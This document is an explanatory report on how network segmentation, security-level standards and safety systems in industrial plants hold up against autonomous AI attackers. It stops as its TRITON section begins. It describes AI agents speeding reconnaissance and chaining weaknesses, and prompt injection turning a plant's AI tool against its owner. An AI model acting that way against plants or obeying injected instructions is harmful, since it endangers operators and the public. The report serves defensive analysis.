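# Does industrial control system segmentation blunt autonomous AI attackers?

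## Control systems, network zones and safety systems explained

Industrial control systems (ICS) are the controllers, operator screens and servers that run factories, power plants and water works. They are a type of operational technology (OT), which means computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, including the heating controls of an office block. Information technology (IT) covers office computers and networks, such as those used for email, files and billing. To keep an intruder in the IT network from reaching the machinery, engineers use segmentation, which means dividing the network into parts and restricting the traffic between them. An attacker who gets past segmentation may still face safety equipment, which dangerous plants keep separate from the control system. Causing a particular physical effect also takes process knowledge, which means knowing which changes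 to that plant would produce it.

These defences were developed to stop human attackers. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools and chooses its own next steps towards a goal, can now do part of an intruder's work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the number of relevant tasks that AI systems can complete on their own is rising. How well the defences still hold back an attacker who uses such agents depends a good deal on how the plant works, as the example of a water tank shows.

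### One water tank

A town keeps its drinking water in a tank on a hill, and a pump at the foot of the hill fills it. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. While it runs, a PLC repeats a short cycle of reading its inputs, working through its program and sending out new commands (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, *PLCBench*, 2026). Here the program compares the level with a target and switches the pump on or off. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the result of each command comes back as the next reading. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's main handbook on the subject, also describes open-loop control, where fixed settings determine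 the output, and manual mode, where people control the system entirely.

Operators watch the tank from a control room, on a screen that shows the level, the state of the pump and any alarms, and they can change the target level from there. Engineers load new programs into the PLC from another computer, the engineering workstation. An intruder at the operator screen can do roughly what an operator can do, while an intruder at the workstation can change how the controller behaves. A utility with many scattered tanks links them all to one control room by radio, telephone line or satellite, an arrangement called supervisory control and data acquisition, or SCADA.

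Suppose the level sensor sticks and keeps reporting a half-empty tank. The PLC would run the pump until the tank overflowed, even though its program contained no error. The tank therefore needs protection that depends on neither the sensor nor the program. High Performance HVAC, a trade site, describes a water tower with a float that serves as an emergency stop and a tube that drains the excess if the tank overfills anyway. In the town's tank, a similar float could cut the pump's power through its own wiring, whatever the PLC commands. The overflow pipe is simpler and has no network connection. EPA's *Sanitary Protection of Drinking Water Storage Tanks* (2016) explains that it releases water when the controls fail to shut off the inflow, which protects the tank from damage. Workers can also intervene. According to WA DOH, Washington State's health department, small water systems commonly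 have a switch that takes the pump off automatic control and lets a worker run it by hand.

Larger and more dangerous plants do the float's job with a safety instrumented system (SIS), which uses separate sensors, logic and valves to bring a process to a safe state when it passes set limits. NIST places these systems mainly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes, and engineers rate each safety function by how often it is allowed to fail on demand. A town's water tank would not normally have an SIS, so the float stands in for it here. Both are useful because they are independent of the control system. Historically, engineers kept the SIS physically and logically apart from the control system so that a fault in one could not disable the other. Some newer designs let the two communicate, and some combine them in a single device. This lets the control room see what the safety system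 sees, but it also creates a network path to the safety system, which the float does not have.

### How the office and the plant came to share a network

OT systems were originally isolated and used special hardware and protocols that few outsiders had reason to learn. Then cheap standard networking replaced proprietary networks, and plants bought ordinary computers with ordinary operating systems. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published with foreign partners in January 2026, lists the benefits that drive connection: real-time analytics, predictive maintenance, and remote monitoring and administration. At the water works, the manager wants tank levels on a laptop, the pump's maker wants running data to predict breakdowns, and the operator on night call wants to avoid driving to the site. Each request looks harmless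 but adds a path into the plant.

Operators cannot defend a plant the way they would an office. WaterWorld's *What is operational technology (OT)?* explains that staff may lose their email if an office computer goes offline, but pumps could stop and storage tanks could overflow if an OT system fails. An office can reboot a machine or install an update overnight, but NIST says that plants must often schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and that both the vendor and the operator need to test an update before installation. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while plant equipment lasts ten to fifteen and sometimes longer. Some plant equipment lacks the capacity for encryption or even a password. In CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), five US government bodies add that many old control protocols are insecure and that operators cannot probe the equipment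 for weaknesses without risking a stoppage. Event logs also tend to be sparse, which makes an intruder harder to notice.

Known flaws therefore stay open for years, and much of the protection has to come from the network boundary. The standard model divides a network into zones, which are groups of assets with the same security needs, and conduits, which are controlled connections between zones. The water works might put the PLC and the pump in one zone, the control room in another and the billing office in a third, with the float's circuit outside all three. A conduit may be a firewall, which filters traffic in both directions, or a unidirectional gateway (also called a data diode), which is hardware that lets data leave a network but not enter it. With a gateway, the manager's laptop can show the level but cannot send a command up the hill. Standards grade zones by the strength of attacker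 they should withstand. A zone diagram can miss connections if the survey behind it is incomplete. NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside a plant, which may appear on no diagram but is still part of the network's edge.

### Five stages from an office computer to serious harm

Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, argued that a serious attack on a plant consists of two operations. The attackers first break in and learn the system, as spies would. Then they develop, test and deliver an attack built for that plant. A finer division into five stages helps in judging barriers, because attackers face a different barrier at each stage.

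| Stage | At the water works | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foothold in IT | The attacker controls a computer in the billing office | Ordinary office security: passwords, updates, monitoring |
| 2. Crossing into OT | The attacker can reach the control room's network and the PLC | Segmentation |
| 3. Usable communication with a controller | The PLC returns valid readings or accepts a change | Unfamiliar equipment and protocols; passwords and key switches on the controller |
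| 4. Physical impact | The water level moves where it should not be, and stays there | Process knowledge; the control program's own corrections; alert operators |
| 5. Serious harm despite safety equipment and operators | The tank suffers damage, or the town goes without safe water for days | The float, the overflow pipe, and people who can run the pump by hand |

The gap between communicating with a controller and having a physical impact is the least obvious one to someone who knows only office computers. Physical impact means a lasting, unwanted change in the controlled process, not just access to a computer. Zhou and colleagues list the ways an attacker can fail to cause such a change even after the PLC has accepted an altered value: the value may play no part in the process, the control program may overwrite it, or the effect may be too weak to last. In the tank example, an attacker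 might change a stored number that only feeds a monthly report. Zhou and colleagues explain that even finding the right value takes work because controllers label things differently. One may store the command to run a pump under a name, while another stores it only under a number.

Assante and Lee wrote that much of the difficulty of an attack lies in steering the process in a designed way, which is far harder than disrupting the control system. They explained that attackers who want a predictable result have to develop their method on stolen data and test it on similar equipment. That can leave a long gap between the break-in and the damage. Assante and Lee also observed that a lot of information about the process sits in office networks, outside the protected zones. A foothold in the billing office may therefore help attackers learn about the process long before it helps them cross into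 those zones.

Real attacks need not pass through the five stages in order. If a controller is connected directly to the internet, the first two barriers are absent. In a July bulletin, CISA (2026) urged water utilities to take such PLCs offline and warned that some are connected through cellular modems missing from any record. A supplier's remote link can have the same effect. An attack may also disrupt the process without reaching the control network, and NCSC tells operators to ask whether the failure of a business system could by itself shut the process down. An intruder may also do damage by accident, because merely searching a control network for devices can interrupt communications that the plant needs, as Assante and Lee noted.

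An attacker can do harm by triggering a safety system that is working correctly. If an attacker drives up the level in a town's tank, the float cuts the pump as designed, and the tank begins to empty. Assante and Lee list triggering a safety function among the effects an attacker might seek. A safety system often keeps an accident from becoming a disaster by stopping the plant, but the stoppage itself may be bad enough for a hospital or a town.

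### Three meanings of "blunt"

The claim that segmentation blunts an attack can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. One meaning is that segmentation stops the attacker. A data diode at the edge of the tank's zone blocks any command sent through it from the office, but it doesn't block commands sent through a forgotten modem on the other side.

They may mean that it slows the attacker. Delay helps only if defenders use it, and Assante and Lee defended the staged view on the grounds that more stages give defenders more chances to notice. AI might have its largest effect on this delay. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) argues that AI creates no new category of attack on OT but amplifies behaviours that already mattered. One is reconnaissance, where a model can assemble manuals, job adverts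 and procurement notices into a picture of the plant. Another is combining small weaknesses, such as a reused password and a badly set firewall rule, into a path. If that is right, AI shortens the delay first, which hurts a utility that reviews its logs once a month more than one that watches them every hour.

Or they may mean that something limits the damage once the attacker gets in. The overflow pipe is the clearest example, because it drains the same amount of water regardless of who caused the overfilling or how quickly they got in. Segmentation can also limit damage if it keeps an attacker who breaks into one pumping station from reaching the others.

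### AI-assisted and autonomous attacks

For years "AI-powered attack" mostly meant a person using AI tools to write better phishing emails or scan for weaknesses faster, as Richard Werner wrote in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* in August 2026. In such AI-assisted attacks a person directs the operation and AI does part of the work, whereas in an autonomous attack the agent carries out the chain of steps without direction. The dividing line is human approval, and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), whose definition covers weapons that states deploy, excludes any system in which a human authorises each action against each target.

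*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a range from a person who acts with AI help to one who configures a system, sets a goal and then steps away. Many cases fall in between. An operation in which AI does nearly all the work and a person steps in only at the critical decisions still counts as AI-assisted. This distinction matters especially at the later barriers, because a person who has run a water works can supply process knowledge that a model lacks, and a model might supply it to a person who has never seen one. An agent working alone has to find it out for itself.

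Five kinds of evidence cover different stages of an attack. Engineering standards describe what a well-built plant should withstand, but not how many plants comply. Surveys and audits give a better idea of compliance, though they are limited by who responds and what the auditors can inspect. Incident reports show that something has happened at least once, but they exist only when a victim noticed the incident and someone published it. Laboratory tests can show what a particular AI agent does under known conditions, often on a cyber range, an isolated imitation network for testing attackers or defenders. The results depend heavily on where the test begins, since an agent that starts with a route to the PLC doesn't have to cross into OT itself. Threat models combine the stages into estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, and those estimates can be no better than the figures they are based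 on.

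## What segmentation standards promise

Engineers who divide up a plant usually start from the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its job. It grew out of Theodore Williams's work at Purdue University. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by nine agencies from seven countries, describes the model as still widely accepted and lists its levels. Level 0 holds sensors, pumps and valves, and level 1 holds the controllers that drive them. Level 2 holds the operator screens, and level 3 holds systems that serve the whole site, such as the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. At the water works, the PLC is at level 1, the control room is at level 2 and the billing office is at level 4.

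The levels improve security only when engineers put barriers between them. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels. A computer in the billing office then cannot contact the PLC directly, so an intruder who starts there has to take over something at each level on the way down.

### From levels to zones

A Purdue level describes what a device does, which is a poor guide to how much harm its misuse could cause. The controllers that fill the tank and dose the water with chlorine both belong at level 1, but a fault in the chlorine dosing could make people ill. IEC 62443, the international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, therefore adds zones and conduits. Cisco's *IoT Security Lab* explains that the series keeps a functional model with five levels and segments those levels into these zones and conduits. The two controllers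 can then share a level but sit in different zones, with different rules about what may communicate with them.

IEC 62443-3-2, the part of the series on risk assessment, gives the owner a method for drawing the zones. The owner starts with an asset inventory and a network diagram, both of which the security vendor Trend Micro lists among the documents needed for zone design. The owner then analyzes what an attacker could do to each part of the plant and groups the equipment accordingly. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4. *IEC 62443*, a guide by the consultancy SEQRED, stresses that owners choose the target for each zone rather than once for the whole plant. Conduits get a level too, and according to PLCnext's *Security levels*, from a controller maker, the level determines which components the owner should select.

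The word "level" has three senses here, which are easy to confuse in sales brochures. The target level is what the owner decided a zone needs. The capability level is what the manufacturer declares a product can reach. The achieved level is what someone finds on inspecting the running system. A water works can buy controllers capable of level 3, leave the default passwords in place, and end up with an achieved level well below 3. Only the achieved level indicates how the plant would fare against an intruder, and determining it requires an audit.

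NIST's guide covers much of the same ground, but private companies do not have to follow it. It recommends separate networks for office and plant because the office needs email and internet access that a control network should not have, and because the two have different rules for approving changes. It also recommends five layers of defence (management, physical security, network, hardware and software), so that no single failure leaves the plant open.

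NIST also describes the limits of a boundary. Companies conventionally trust users who are already inside, and a firewall between two zones does not stop an intruder from moving around within one of them. The usual remedy is zero trust, in which the system checks each request close to the resource. Many PLCs and operator screens cannot support it, so NIST suggests applying it from level 3 upwards. The levels where the pump gets its commands therefore still depend largely on the boundary for protection. Defenders do have an advantage at those levels, because traffic on a control network is repetitive and predictable, and an unusual message should stand out if anyone is watching.

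### The rules for the North American grid

Large grid operators in North America have less choice. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, approves the standards and can enforce them. The segmentation rule, CIP-005, requires operators to control traffic to and from important grid systems through an "electronic security perimeter", with additional controls on remote access by staff and vendors. NERC (2024) explained that the newest version, CIP-005-8, keeps the perimeter but also allows zero trust designs that do not depend on one. FERC approved it in March 2026 as one of eleven revised standards in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026).

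The CIP standards sort systems into high, medium and low impact, and the perimeter rule does not apply to the low-impact ones. FERC (2026) announced new baseline controls for them, citing the risk of coordinated attacks on many small systems. That risk is greater if attackers can run many copies of an AI agent, since coordinating attacks across dozens of sites used to require a team.

CIP-015 is based on the assumption that someone will get through the perimeter. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) explains that the older rules concentrated on keeping unauthorised people out, which left a gap wherever a vendor or employee with legitimate access brought the danger in. An attacker inside could gain higher privileges, move between devices and run malicious code without crossing the monitored perimeter again. The new standard requires operators to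 look for and evaluate anomalous activity inside the perimeter, keep the relevant data, and protect those data from deletion or tampering.

FERC judged even this too narrow, because attackers could compromise the systems that control electronic and physical access, which often sit outside the perimeter, and then enter as trusted traffic. It ordered NERC to extend the monitoring to those systems, and approved the resulting standard, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026. The first duties do not bind control centres until October 2028, and the last take effect in October 2031, according to *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) by Dragos, which sells such monitoring.

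FERC expects the monitoring to catch attackers before they gain operational control, but its summary of the three requirements includes no deadline for responding to an alert. An operator could comply and still respond too slowly to stop an agent that works through the night.

### Security levels and the attacker they assume

IEC 62443 defines its four security levels by the kind of attacker a zone should withstand. ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standards, gives the definitions as follows.

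| Level | Kind of violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental | None specified | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

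OT Security Notes (2026) recommends level 2 as a baseline for most industrial sites, level 3 for energy, water and chemical plants, and level 4 only for targets of national security value.

AI could blur the line between security levels 2 and 3. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* describes the level 2 attacker as an isolated individual with generic skills. With an AI agent that had absorbed the controller manuals and could work with industrial protocols, this person would have level 3 skills while still acting alone and with the same motivation. A factory that chose level 2 because it expected only lone amateurs would then face an attacker its risk assessment did not allow for. PLCnext associates level 2 with automated tools that attackers aim at a wide range of plants, and level 3 with tools that they adapt to one plant. An agent that adapted itself to each plant it came across would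 fit both descriptions.

Although the definitions of the security levels refer to attackers, in practice the levels work as lists of technical requirements, which stay the same whoever is attacking. Trend Micro illustrates this with SR 5.1, the requirement on network segmentation. Under IEC 62443-3-3, it adds physical segmentation at level 2, independence from non-control networks at level 3, and isolation of the most critical networks at level 4. A control network that runs on its own equipment and does not depend on the office network is as separate from an AI agent as it is from a person.

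The reply is strongest for requirements of that kind. Other requirements protect a plant by making an attack laborious, and they weaken if attackers can get that labour easily. On balance, AI leaves the meaning of level 3 mostly intact but makes level 2 the wrong choice for more plants. The standard allows for this, because owners can repeat the risk assessment and raise the target. Its promoters also expect the threat to change. ISASecure, which certifies products against the series, already lists growth in attackers' means, resources, skills and motivation among the reasons that control systems have become more vulnerable. But raising a target costs money, and an assessment stays out of date until the owner repeats it.

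The argument also assumes that agents have usable industrial skills, which only tests can show. Even an agent that met the level 3 definition of skill could lack the process knowledge needed to cause a physical impact.

### What each kind of boundary lets through

Security levels are abstract, so an owner still has to choose a specific boundary and install it. NCSC's connectivity guidance, the official advice on this choice, sets out goals rather than minimum requirements. According to Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance*, it strongly favours designs in which the plant sends data out and accepts no unsolicited connections. Waterfall sells hardware for such designs, but its reading is fair. It is harder to dismiss as salesmanship Waterfall's warning that applying the guidance takes expertise the smallest sites generally lack.

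The table below compares five boundaries, from most open to most closed. Its judgements about speed, persistence and skill are based on what each design permits, not on experiments.

| Boundary | What can cross | What helps the attacker | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat network (no internal boundary) | Anything, in both directions | Speed, since little stands between entry and the controllers | Cheap to run; hard to contain an intruder |
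| Firewall | Traffic that matches the rules, and the replies to it | Skill and persistence in finding a mistake; speed in using a new flaw before the operator fixes it | Continual care of rules and updates |
| Buffer network with controlled remote access | Sessions relayed through an intermediate system | Persistence in waiting for a session or a stolen login; speed once a session opens | Staff to approve and watch sessions; slower help from vendors |
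| Unidirectional gateway | Data going out, nothing coming back | None of the three for sending a command; skill for interpreting the data that leave | No remote adjustments through it; updates need another way in |
| No connection | Nothing by network; people still bring in laptops and drives | Mainly persistence, in waiting for someone to carry something in | No remote view; site visits for everything |

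NCSC gives the example of a flat network where a contractor who logs in remotely to service one machine can reach every other device as well. Exploiting this access doesn't require cleverness. A flat network also limits the operator in an emergency, because the only way to isolate the site is to cut off all its outside connections.

A firewall improves on this by letting people specify which connections to allow. The simplest rules filter by address and type of traffic, which NCSC treats as the minimum between zones. More capable firewalls inspect the content and can distinguish a request to read the tank level from a command to change it. But people can make mistakes in the rules, and the firewall is itself a computer with flaws that its maker has to fix. Finding one bad rule among hundreds is tedious, but that doesn't deter an AI agent. NCSC advises operators to prefer firewalls that they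 can update and replace without stopping the plant, since they can seldom do the same with the equipment behind them.

NCSC wants every connection to start from inside the plant, so that nothing at the network edge accepts connections from outside. NIST points out that outbound connections can also be a significant risk and suggests making the outbound rules as strict as the inbound ones. The two recommendations are compatible, because a plant that makes only ordinary outbound connections through a firewall is harder to find, but whatever it connects to can still reach it through replies.

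A buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone, sits between the plant and office networks. Outsiders connect to a broker there, which checks who they are and relays the session. Office staff get readings from a copy of the historian in the buffer and never connect to the original. NCSC adds just-in-time access, under which the connection exists only while someone needs it. If the pump's maker can connect only for two hours on a Tuesday, an intruder with the maker's password is limited to those two hours, which the operator can monitor. An AI agent can still gain from waiting and retrying, but each attempt has to pass through the monitored broker. That makes the broker the main target, so NCSC insists that operators keep it updated and use modern authentication.

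Unlike a firewall or a broker, a unidirectional gateway enforces its limit in hardware, so misconfiguration cannot make it let commands in, as it may with a firewall. An agent's skill at finding software mistakes gives it no advantage against a link with no return path. NIST notes that a gateway between levels 2 and 3 may protect everything below it from problems at levels 3, 4 and 5. In a crisis, the operator can also cut every other link and still receive readings through the gateway.

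NCSC cautions that a diode forces data to flow one way but does not check what passes through. A diode that points into the plant, for example to deliver files, can therefore let in malicious ones. Some sites install two diodes facing opposite ways so that software can communicate in both directions, which NCSC classes as a design to avoid. Even a correctly installed diode lets out readings that a patient attacker can use to learn how the process behaves.

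The most closed boundaries are inconvenient, which is why owners make exceptions to them. The town's operator on night call, for example, can see through the gateway that the tank is low but has to drive up the hill to fix it. After a few winter nights, someone will propose adding a modem so the operator can respond remotely, bypassing the gateway.

### The usual exceptions

Vendor access is probably the hardest exception to refuse, because a pump's maker may be the only party able to repair its control software. If each supplier has its own permanent way in, an attacker who compromises one supplier gains its access to every customer, and the traffic looks legitimate at each. NCSC recommends that all suppliers share a single controlled route through the buffer network, and that contracts let the operator tighten the rules later.

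Shared credentials undermine segmentation. Control rooms often use one login for a whole shift, as NIST acknowledges, because nobody wants an operator locked out during an emergency. The log then shows that "the control room" changed a setting, but not which person did. A shared login is also close to ideal for an attacker with a stolen password, because it works on many machines and its use at odd hours surprises nobody. An agent can try one password across a plant far more quickly than a person could, and even a strong firewall won't stop a login that its rules allow.

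Cellular links, such as the unrecorded modems at water utilities, bypass the boundary. NCSC warns that internet scanning services index exposed industrial devices for anyone to find, and that an operator with many sites and several network providers may struggle even to list its own addresses. Agents make repetitive work like searching these indexes easy. Defenders can run the same searches, and NCSC recommends doing so continuously.

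Portable media and laptops cross every boundary, including the gap around a plant with no outside connection. Engineers carry in software updates because an isolated controller has no other way to receive them. In NCSC's example, someone plugs an infected laptop into a production network and the malware spreads. An AI agent on a remote server gains little from this route because it cannot direct anything inside unless a link leads back out. Without that link, whatever the laptop carries has to work unsupervised, using only what the attacker knew beforehand.

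Operators are now adding another exception to segmentation by installing AI. According to the December 2025 guidance from nine agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they spot failing equipment, for example, while language models mostly serve the business levels, sometimes using data exported from the plant. The agencies warn that AI can create new attack paths exposed to the internet. Some control devices already come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function, so an owner could open such a path by replacing an old controller. The agencies advise owners to ask whether a product can run on site without constant contact with the vendor's cloud, and to keep the ability to turn off its AI features.

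An AI tool also collects the information an attacker most needs. Predicting breakdowns takes years of sensor readings, and a tool that answers engineers' questions may hold network diagrams, control logic and safety documents. CISA and its partners note that attackers could use such centralised data to plan a more targeted physical effect. Process knowledge once scattered across binders, old computers and the memories of long-serving staff ends up in one searchable place, quite possibly outside the protected zones.

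The damage an intruder could do through the tool depends on what the operator lets the tool do. Suppose the water works buys an assistant that forecasts demand. If it only reads copied data in the buffer network, an attacker who hijacks it learns a lot about the tank but cannot fill it. If it can also change the target level, hijacking it is roughly like sitting at the operator's screen. The attacker might not need to break in, because prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model reads) can make a tool act against its owner. The agencies recommend that plants push data out to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access inwards, so that the AI does not become a "persistent attack path into OT". They also want a human to approve active control, and they advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

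## What safety systems promise, and the attack that reached one

Engineers protected dangerous plants long before intruders were a concern, because valves stick, sensors drift and people make mistakes. An attacker who crosses every network boundary still faces that protection, but engineers designed it for accidents, and some of it works only if nobody is trying to defeat it.

### Layers of protection

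IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in refineries, chemical works and similar plants, treats protection as a series of layers. The standard defines a layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation (IEC, 2003). For example, a refinery vessel may burst if its pressure gets too high, so the ordinary control system adjusts a valve to hold the pressure steady. If that fails, an alarm sounds and an operator should step in. If the pressure keeps rising, the SIS shuts off the feed at a fixed limit. The last safeguard against bursting is a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure forces it open. Beyond that, walls that contain a spill and evacuation plans can only reduce the harm.

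The table shows how much engineers count on each layer. The figure for operators comes from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the figures for ordinary control and the SIS come from IEC 61511.

| Layer | How much engineers count on it | Can an intruder alter it through software? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Cuts the risk by less than 10 times | Yes |
| Alarm and operator | Operator fails 1 time in 10, or at best 1 in 100 | Yes, if the alarm passes through the control system |
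| SIS | Fails on 1 demand in 10 to 1 in 100,000, depending on its grade | Yes, if its logic runs on a programmable controller |
| Relief valve or similar device | Depends on the device and its upkeep | No |

Ordinary control gets little credit for reducing risk, partly because, as IEC notes, the control system may have caused the problem. Protective logic inside an ordinary controller, which researchers have tested against AI agents, belongs to this first layer. Operators get little credit because people under pressure miss things. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a risk reduction factor above 10 only if the plant manages the alarm to the same standard as an SIS.

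### One dangerous event in 2,000 years

IEC 61511 assigns each safety function of an SIS, such as closing the feed, a safety integrity level (SIL), which sets the average probability that the function will fail when needed. Marszal (2016), in *Security process hazard analysis review*, contrasts SILs with the security levels of IEC 62443, which set no probability.

| SIL | Chance of failure on each demand | With one demand every ten years, one dangerous event in |
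|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 years |

Level 4 is rare in the process industries, and IEC tells designers to avoid needing it, because few plants can keep up that performance for the life of the equipment.

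The right-hand column is simple multiplication. Suppose the pressure in the vessel reaches its limit once every ten years, and the device that should shut off the feed fails on 1 demand in 200, which puts it in SIL 2. Then 1/10 × 1/200 = 1/2,000, or one dangerous event in 2,000 years. A company with a hundred such vessels should still expect one event every twenty years, which is a good reason to fit a relief valve as well. The 1 in 200 is an average. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains that the chance of a hidden fault grows over time until someone finds and repairs the fault.

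The calculation assumes that the rise in pressure and the failure of the shut-off device are independent. That is usually fair for accidents, since a fault in the device does not make the pressure rise. But an intruder who can both raise the pressure and disable the device can make the two happen together. The device then fails almost every time it is needed, and the intruder chooses when the pressure rises.

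Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker who controls both systems and wants to do harm appears once every 500 years. Together with accidents, which happen once every 2,000 years, that makes one dangerous event every 400 years. A device ten times more reliable would reduce accidents to one every 20,000 years, but there would still be a dangerous event about every 490 years. The money would be better spent on keeping the attacker away from the device.

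The IEC separates random hardware failures, which occur at predictable rates, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause, such as a software mistake, and no statistical rate. A deliberate change to a safety program is much closer to a systematic failure, because it has no measurable rate and can affect every identical device in the plant on the same day.

### When two layers share a weakness

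*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, covers the general case. If two barriers fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, both fail together with probability q₁q₂. If a shared cause can also defeat both, with probability q_cc, that probability rises to q_cc + (1 − q_cc)q₁q₂. For example, two independent barriers that each fail 1 time in 100 fail together 1 time in 10,000, but with a shared cause that strikes 1 time in 1,000, they fail together about 1 time in 900. The shared cause could be a power supply, or an engineer's computer that can reprogram both barriers.

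Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, worked out how this affects the safety calculation for an overflowing chemical reactor, which they simulated on a control system testbed at Qatar University. They began with layer of protection analysis, the usual method for deciding how good an SIS has to be. The largest cause of an overflow was a control system failure, which they expected once in ten years. They assumed the wall around the reactor would fail to hold 1 spill in 100 and operators would miss 1 in 10, which leaves one accident in 10,000 years. Their target was one in a million years, so the SIS had to cut the remaining risk by a factor of about 100, or 113 with the smaller causes included.

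Tantawy and colleagues then added attackers and a data link between the SIS and the control system, like those many plants keep. They assumed a 0.3% chance that attackers would defeat the SIS directly and a 4.3% chance that attackers in the control system would reach it through the link. The required risk reduction rose from 113 times to 500 times. Both figures fall within SIL 2, so a manager who looked only at the grade would not see the increase.

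A more reliable device cannot always make up for weak security. In the same reactor, once the chance of a successful direct attack passes about 0.7%, even an SIS that never broke down would miss the target. Tantawy and colleagues chose their attack probabilities for illustration and concede that no agreed data exist, so the exact thresholds mean little. But AI makes the problem they describe harder, because an attacker's chances can change when a better model comes out, while a valve fails at much the same rate from year to year.

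How much protection a plant loses depends on how much its control and safety systems share. If no data link connects them, an intruder in the control system can raise the pressure but cannot tamper with the device that responds to it, so the ordinary multiplication holds again. IEC permits the systems to exchange operating information as long as this does not compromise safety, and a link that only sends readings out of the SIS fits that rule well. A shared network is weaker, because any compromised computer on it can try to contact the safety controllers. A shared engineering station is weaker still. It is normally used to change the programs on both systems, so an intruder there may not need to find a flaw in either.

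Sharing networks and workstations saves the cost of buying and maintaining a second set. HSE accepts connections if the plant can explain how it keeps the systems independent. It also recommends backing up electronic protection with a different technology, such as a relief valve. IEC 61511 normally requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the SIS's logic, so people can act even when they cannot trust the computer.

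### Reviews that assume an intruder

Hazardous plants already hold regular reviews in which engineers go through the equipment piece by piece, asking what could go wrong and what would stop it. These reviews generally consider unintentional causes such as human error and equipment failure (Cormier and Ng, 2018, *Cybersecurity Consideration in Process Hazard Analysis*). Marszal proposed going through the list again to ask whether someone who controlled the plant's computers could both cause each accident and defeat every safeguard against it. If so, the reviewers either require stronger network security for that part of the plant or add a safeguard that software cannot alter. Otherwise, they move on to the next accident.

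Marszal's example is a reactor in which a chemical reacts with hydrogen and gives off heat. Cool hydrogen, fed in between stages, keeps the temperature down. If that supply stops, the reaction heats up, which speeds it up further, until the vessel and its pipes melt. A computer controls the cool hydrogen, so an intruder could stop it. The plant's safeguards are one SIS function and two alarms that call for an operator, and all three also depend on computers. A relief valve would not help, because the danger is heat. He proposes duplicating the safety function in simple analogue electronics, which have no program for an intruder to change, with a separate temperature sensor and a relay that cuts power to the shut-off valve.

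The analogue duplicate can also reduce what the plant must spend on its network, because with it in place this accident no longer requires the network to meet any security level. Without it, Marszal's sample criteria require security level 2 if the worst outcome is one death, and level 4 if a toxic cloud could kill several people outside the plant. Most plants could reach level 4 only with difficult and expensive changes.

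Marszal's claim that safeguards of this kind can protect a plant against virtually any conceivable cyberattack is too strong. His review starts from the accidents that earlier reviewers thought of, so a team will have no safeguard against an accident it never imagined. Still, the questions take little effort to ask, and the practice is spreading. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, IEC 61511 now requires a security risk assessment of the SIS.

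Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, goes further with a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell the team to assume that the attacker is already inside, holds every password, understands the process, and has the equipment and engineers to exploit it. The team then goes through four steps:

1. Choose the events that the organisation could not bear.
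2. Map the systems that those events depend on.
3. Work out what an attacker would need to know and reach to cause them.
4. Change the equipment or the process so that a cyberattack cannot produce the physical effect. Where that is impossible, use the list from step 3 to watch for an attacker gathering what the attack needs.

This method goes out of date more slowly than a security level, because it already assumes the attacker has the access, skill and process knowledge that an AI agent might supply. Its main drawback is the expert time it takes. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes a natural gas company with thousands of miles of pipeline, where the team identified a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection. It also reports more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018, licences to 11 companies, and over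 35 engagements with utilities and defence sites, which are unlikely to include a small water utility.

### TRITON

In 2017 intruders reached the safety instrumented systems (SIS) of Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Their malware, known as Triton or Trisis, was the first to target an SIS, according to CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)*. E&E News published the fullest public account, based on interviews and unpublished documents.

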